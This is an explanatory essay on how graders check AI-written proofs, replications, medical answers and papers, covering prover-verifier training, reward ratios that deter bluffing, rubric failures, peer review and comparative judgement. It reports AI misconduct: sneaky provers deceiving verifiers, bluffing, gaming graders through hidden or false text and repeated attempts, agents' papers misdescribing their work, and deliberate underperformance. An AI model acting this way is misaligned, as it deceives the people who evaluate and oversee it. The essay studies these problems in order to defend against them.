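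Penalties work on authors who have a reputation to lose, but they are less effective when someone submits thousands of AI-generated proofs through an anonymous account. A technical precaution is to show the grader only what a human reader would see, such as an image of each page. This prevents invisible text from influencing the grader, but not visible text, such as a false claim that an expert has already checked the proof.

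### Training authors to write checkable proofs

Developers can also train models to write proofs that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a small model, the verifier, to judge solutions to school mathematics problems. They rewarded a larger model, the prover, for correct solutions that the verifier accepted. They also trained a "sneaky" prover to write wrong solutions that the verifier would accept, and used those solutions to improve the verifier.

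Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. People working under time pressure also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although nobody had trained that prover on their judgements. They became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, which means the same process also made that prover better at deceiving people.

This method needs an answer key during training, because the developer has to know which solutions are wrong. Answer keys exist for school problems but not for most new proofs. The helpful prover also solved fewer problems than a model trained only to get the right answer. A verifier that catches one sneaky prover's errors may still miss those of a stronger author, or a kind of error that the sneaky prover never produced.

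*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) shows how the size of the rewards can decide whether a model gives checkable answers. In one experiment, a model has to say whether a short program is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the program fails, and running the program will confirm or refute this. No test can fully confirm the answer "correct". A grader of proofs faces a similar imbalance, because it can point to the step where a proof fails but has no single step to point to when the proof is correct.

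Suppose the reward is *b* for answering "correct" and *r* for a bug report that works, and the model's bug reports work a share *p* of the time. On a buggy program, an attempt to find the bug earns *pr* on average, while a bluff earns *b* every time. Honesty should therefore survive when

$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1$$

For a model whose bug reports work 70% of the time, *r* has to be more than about 1.43 times *b*. In tests of this rule on programs, logic puzzles and school mathematics, no run with a ratio above 1 ended with the model bluffing nearly all the time. In some runs with a ratio slightly below 1, the model also stayed honest, because it got better at the checkable task before bluffing took over.

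Raising the reward too far causes the opposite problem. When the ratio was 3, both models trained on programs called about half of the correct programs buggy. A grader trained with too large a reward for finding errors might likewise reject good proofs.

In the logic puzzles, a program could check a certificate for either answer. When the researchers rewarded only valid certificates, the models stayed between 90% and 99.5% honest. This is the best arrangement where it is possible, but a reader who finds no fault in an ordinary proof has no such certificate.

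### What each defence assumes

| Defence | It works if |
|---|---|
| Confidential marking scheme | the author can't infer the scheme from past schemes or marks |
| Fresh graders | their mistakes differ from the old graders', and the author hasn't practised on them |
| Limit on attempts | someone can count all the attempts |
| Oral questioning | the author can't predict the questions, and the grader can check the answers |
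| Formal checking | the formal statement is faithful and the checker has no bug the author can exploit |

A confidential marking scheme protects an olympiad because each student sits the exam once and sees the marks only afterwards. It offers little protection in training, where the model gets a mark for every answer. Mahmoud and colleagues' models never saw the marking criteria during training, but they still learned what the weak grader would accept.

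The three stronger judges exposed that problem because they had taken no part in the training. A developer who then uses them to choose between versions of the model begins to select for their mistakes too. It therefore makes sense to reserve some graders, preferably including people, for a final test.

For the grader in the earlier example, reducing the limit from fifty attempts to five cuts the chance that at least one wrong proof passes from 92% to 23%. But it doesn't make any single pass more trustworthy. If each attempt has a 2% chance of being correct, a proof that passes is still correct only 27% of the time, whichever attempt it was. A limit also fails if the grader is a public model, because the author can run the model privately and submit only proofs that it passes.

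Oral questioning helps because the author must commit to a proof before hearing the questions. Katz's questions exposed a serious flaw in Wiles's proof, but one famous success doesn't show how well questioning works in general. An AI system can answer any question fluently, so the grader has to check the answer as carefully as the proof. It may be easier to set a task with a checkable result. Helff and colleagues did this by renaming the trains, and Son and colleagues by testing whether a solution helps with neighbouring problems.

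Formal checking depends least on the author's honesty, because the kernel applies the same rules to every proof, no matter how many attempts the author makes. Unless the author found a bug, Lean would have rejected every "proof" of QEDBench's false algebra statement. A solver who noticed that one of QEDBench's statements was false could have proved its negation, and Lean would have accepted that proof without deducting a point for failing to follow instructions.

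## Do these practices work for arguments that are not proofs?

Most of the reasoning people want from AI systems rests on evidence and judgement, and even a very good argument may have a false conclusion. Lean can't check whether a patient needs to go to hospital or whether an experiment supports its conclusion. Graders of such work have borrowed practices from olympiads and journals, with mixed results.

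### Marking schemes with thousands of items

In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked AI agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers by writing all the code from scratch. For each paper, the researchers spent several weeks writing a marking scheme with one of the paper's authors. Each scheme is a tree that divides the paper's main contributions into smaller and smaller requirements, until an expert could check each one in less than 15 minutes. The 20 schemes contain 8,316 of these smallest requirements.

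The grader marks each item as met or not met. Every larger requirement then gets the weighted average of the scores below it:

$$s = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here *s*ᵢ is the score of one part and *w*ᵢ is its importance, or weight. If a requirement has two parts with weights 3 and 1, and the agent meets only the first, the requirement scores 75%. Repeating this calculation up the tree gives a score for the whole attempt.

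Some items test whether the code looks correct, some whether it ran, and some whether the results match the paper. Matching the results would be enough for a successful replication, but Starace and colleagues added the other two kinds so that scores would rise gradually as agents improved.

People needed tens of hours to mark one attempt, so the researchers used a language model instead. On partial replications of five papers, o3-mini agreed with expert markers on 83% of items and cost $66 per attempt. o1 agreed on 84% but cost $830.

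The best agent in the main test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21%. On three of the papers, people who had a machine-learning PhD or were working towards one scored 41% after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts at each paper. The agents are long out of date, but the human score shows that a mark below 50% can represent good work.

*PAPERBENCHX* (2026) extends the idea to other sciences. It gives credit only for evidence that appears when the graders rerun the agent's work from a clean start, so an agent can't earn points just by describing what it did.

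### High marks for a failed replication

PaperBench's schemes add up small points, a practice olympiad schemes often avoid so that fragments can't pass for a solution. Suppose a paper claims that a new training method halves a model's error rate and saves time and memory, and two researchers, Fay and Gus, try to replicate the paper.

| Item | Weight | Fay | Gus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code is correct | 35 | 35 | 35 |
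| The experiments ran to the end | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| The error rate halves | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| The savings in time and memory match | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **80** | **75** |

Fay ranks first even though her experiments don't show the paper's main result. Giving that result more weight would put Gus first, but Fay would still get a respectable score. An olympiad captain would probably cap any attempt without the main result at about 30 and take a few points off Gus for the missing savings.

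Real scores show the same problem. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026) had four model judges score 792 attempts at biology data analysis. Attempts with a wrong final result still averaged 45.8%, while those with a correct result averaged 72.2%. On PaperBench, o1 scored 43.4% when the judge looked only at its code, but 24.4% when the code also had to run and produce the right results.

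A cap isn't always fair, however. The setter of an olympiad problem knows the statement is true, so a student who doesn't prove it has failed. But Fay may have done everything properly and found that the paper's main claim is wrong. The grader has to find out why her results differ before deciding what they are worth.

Adding up points is reasonable when a developer wants to measure gradual progress, but it makes more sense to judge separately whether a replication succeeded. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) uses five broad headings instead of hundreds of items, including how well the replication supports the original paper's claim and whether the agent acted honestly.

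A long list can also miss how the parts of an argument fit together. *Into the Unknown* (2026) describes an AI-written paper that compared its method with several earlier ones. The model judge gave it credit for engaging with the literature. An expert agreed that the comparisons were there, but objected that they didn't explain why the new method was designed the way it was.

### Physicians' criteria for medical advice

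OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) tests how well language models answer health questions. Physicians wrote the marking criteria, which award points for useful content and deduct them for harmful content. *GAPS* (2025) objects that the physicians chose the criteria and their weights without a transparent rationale.

Dividing a judgement into small yes-or-no questions doesn't by itself make experts agree. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by physicians on whether answers met 34 widely used criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two physicians giving random verdicts at that rate would disagree on about 35%. The quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) is therefore a little under 0.4, which is close to the 0.34 for the NeurIPS committees in 2021 and far below the 0.95 for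 First Proof's referees.

Replacing the harshest or most lenient physicians would do little to reduce disagreement, since differences between individuals explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. The odds that physicians would disagree were about two and a half times as high when the question was ambiguous or left out relevant information, but genuine medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. Clearer, more complete questions should therefore help a little, although missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

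HealthBench uses GPT-4.1 to apply the criteria. The model's agreement with physicians was 0.709 on macro-F1, a statistic on which 1 is perfect. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the check on 3,000 answers and got 0.707. The model agrees with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other.

However, a grader can apply every criterion correctly and still miss a dangerous mistake. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model add one clinical error, such as a dose a hundred times too high, to an otherwise unchanged answer. Clinicians reviewed a sample of the altered answers and judged in 80% of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Yet the most common result was the same score for both versions. On HealthBench, the original beat the altered version only 60% of the time, counting a tie as half a win, where guessing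 would give 50%.

The criteria often caught bad advice about treatment or about waiting to see a doctor, because the people who wrote them had expected such mistakes. They were much worse at catching wrong doses and numerical thresholds. An olympiad marker can take points off a complete solution for a mistake that nobody predicted. But an additive scheme has no item for an unexpected mistake, so the answer keeps all its points.

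Farrow and colleagues tried looking up each claim separately in 380 pairs that had tied. This caught about 78% of the added errors. But it also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers, and nobody checked how many of those flags were right.

### AI-written papers in peer review

In 2025, a team from the company Sakana AI and several universities submitted three AI-written papers to an ICLR workshop, with the organisers' agreement. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team's system came up with the ideas, ran the experiments and wrote the papers. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might be AI-written, but not which ones.

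One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough for acceptance, and the other two scored too low. The team withdrew the successful paper, as arranged beforehand. The standard for acceptance was fairly low. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% for the main ICLR conference.

Nobody edited the papers, but people chose which ones to submit. They picked three of about forty ideas, ran the system several times on each, and submitted the best paper from each set. The result shows that the system could produce an acceptable workshop paper, but not how often it would do so.

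The successful paper tested a way to help neural networks handle new combinations of familiar parts, and reported that it didn't work. When the team checked the code, they found that the training and test data overlapped by about 57%, which could make the results unreliable. The paper's description of the method was also misleading. The method constrained the representations of the inputs, but readers could easily think it constrained the network's hidden states (its internal memory). One reviewer made this mistake while recommending acceptance, and reported being confident in the review.

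A written proof contains the reasons for its conclusion, but an experimental paper only reports what happened, so even a careful referee may have no way to discover a fault such as overlapping data. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a test by Luo and colleagues of whether audits could detect hidden faults in method. Audits of the paper alone were right 53.7% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Audits that also used records of the work were right 81.5% of the time.

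Later tests have looked at many more AI-written papers. In *FARS*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) kept all 166 papers their system produced instead of selecting the best. Volunteers reviewed 140 of them and found a few strong papers, but also narrow experiments, weak methods and problems with integrity.

*Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined 540 verdicts on papers by AI agents, of which 450 were failures for integrity. Invented values were rare. More often, an agent's paper described work similar, but not identical, to what the agent had done, for example by giving a different length of training. Papers by GPT-6 Astra passed every check of whether the code matched the text, while those by six other agents failed between 56% and 84% of these checks.

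Automated reviewers may let more weak papers through than human reviewers do. Lu and colleagues compared their automated reviewer's decisions with ICLR's on papers from 2025, and took the figures for human reviewers from the 2021 NeurIPS experiment.

| Reviewer | Rejected papers it would accept | Accepted papers it would reject |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 17% | 52% |
| Automated | 52% | 17% |

Both were right about 66% of the time, averaged over accepted and rejected papers. But the automated reviewer would have accepted about three times as many of the rejected papers.

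Editors can also question the people who submit papers. In August 2026, Nihar Shah, an editor of the journal *TMLR*, was about to reject ten papers and invited their authors to talk to him first. He spoke with authors from seven of the papers. According to 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？顶刊主编一问，作者啥都答不上来* (2026), three papers' authors couldn't answer basic questions, such as what the problem was or what a symbol meant. An author who can't explain the notation has almost certainly not checked the argument. Because all ten papers were already likely to be rejected, these conversations don't show how common such authors are.

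### Choosing the better of two arguments

Graders who can't agree on a mark may still agree about which of two arguments is better. In comparative judgement, they see many pairs of scripts and choose the better one in each pair. The Bradley–Terry model then turns their choices into a scale. It gives each script *i* a quality θᵢ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i}+e^{\theta_j}}$$

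A computer gives each script a quality score, using the scores that make the graders' actual choices most likely. The better of two scripts should win 73% of the time if their scores are 1 unit apart, and 88% of the time if they are 2 units apart.

This method removes differences in severity, since a harsh grader and a lenient one can make the same choices. *RubricAtlas* (2026) shows why that could be useful. Two model judges marked 989 research reports against the same checklists. One gave scores 8 points lower on average, but both ranked the AI agents that wrote the reports in almost the same order.

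Researchers often measure the method's reliability with scale separation reliability, which estimates how much of the variation in the final scores is real and how much comes from having too few comparisons. A value of 1 is perfect. According to *Fewer Comparisons, Higher Bar*, a blog post by RM Compare, a company that sells comparative judgement software, the usual guidance since a 2018 meta-analysis has been 26 to 37 comparisons per script for a reliability of about 0.90. The company argues that newer research allows higher reliability with less work. At 30 comparisons per script, a hundred scripts would need 1,500 comparisons, because each comparison involves two scripts. That may be manageable for short answers but would be a huge amount of work for long research papers.

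*On the bias and stability of the results of comparative judgment* warns that this measure can be too high when graders have different ideas of quality, or when some software chooses the pairs. In *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, Kinnear, Jones and Davies discuss another common measure, split-halves reliability, which involves dividing the data in two, making a scale from each half and checking how well the scales match. If each half comes from different graders, this directly tests whether other people would produce a similar ranking.

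Even a perfectly reliable ranking doesn't show whether any of the arguments is sound. Adding 5 to every θ in the formula leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the graders' choices contain no information about where to set a pass mark. Graders may also prefer the more fluent argument, and the ranking won't show that they did.

To set a pass mark, the organisers could mix in some arguments that experts have already judged to be just good enough or not quite good enough. They could then see whether each new argument ranks above or below these examples. But the experts must first agree about the examples.

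### Deliberately poor work

Graders normally assume that authors are trying to do well. If an AI system deliberately did poor work, a reviewer who saw only that work could easily conclude that the system wasn't capable of more. Comparing it with the system's work on similar tasks might show that it could do better.

### What graders have to agree on

Some of these practices work only if graders agree on what counts as correct, while others can help even if they don't.

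| Practice | Does it need an agreed standard of correctness? |
|---|---|
| Deducting points from full marks | Yes, for what a complete answer contains |
| Counting false passes and false fails | Yes, for which arguments are sound |
| Planting errors to test graders | Only for the planted errors |
| Rerunning code or looking up sources | Only for the particular result or claim |
| Marking independently and comparing marks | No |
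| Comparative judgement | No for a ranking, yes for a pass mark |
| Asking authors to explain their work | No, if the aim is to test whether they understand it |

An answer can contain some claims that experts agree on and others that they dispute. Physicians may disagree about how soon a patient should see a doctor but agree that a dose is a hundred times too high. A grader can fail the answer for the dose alone and report how the physicians divided on urgency.
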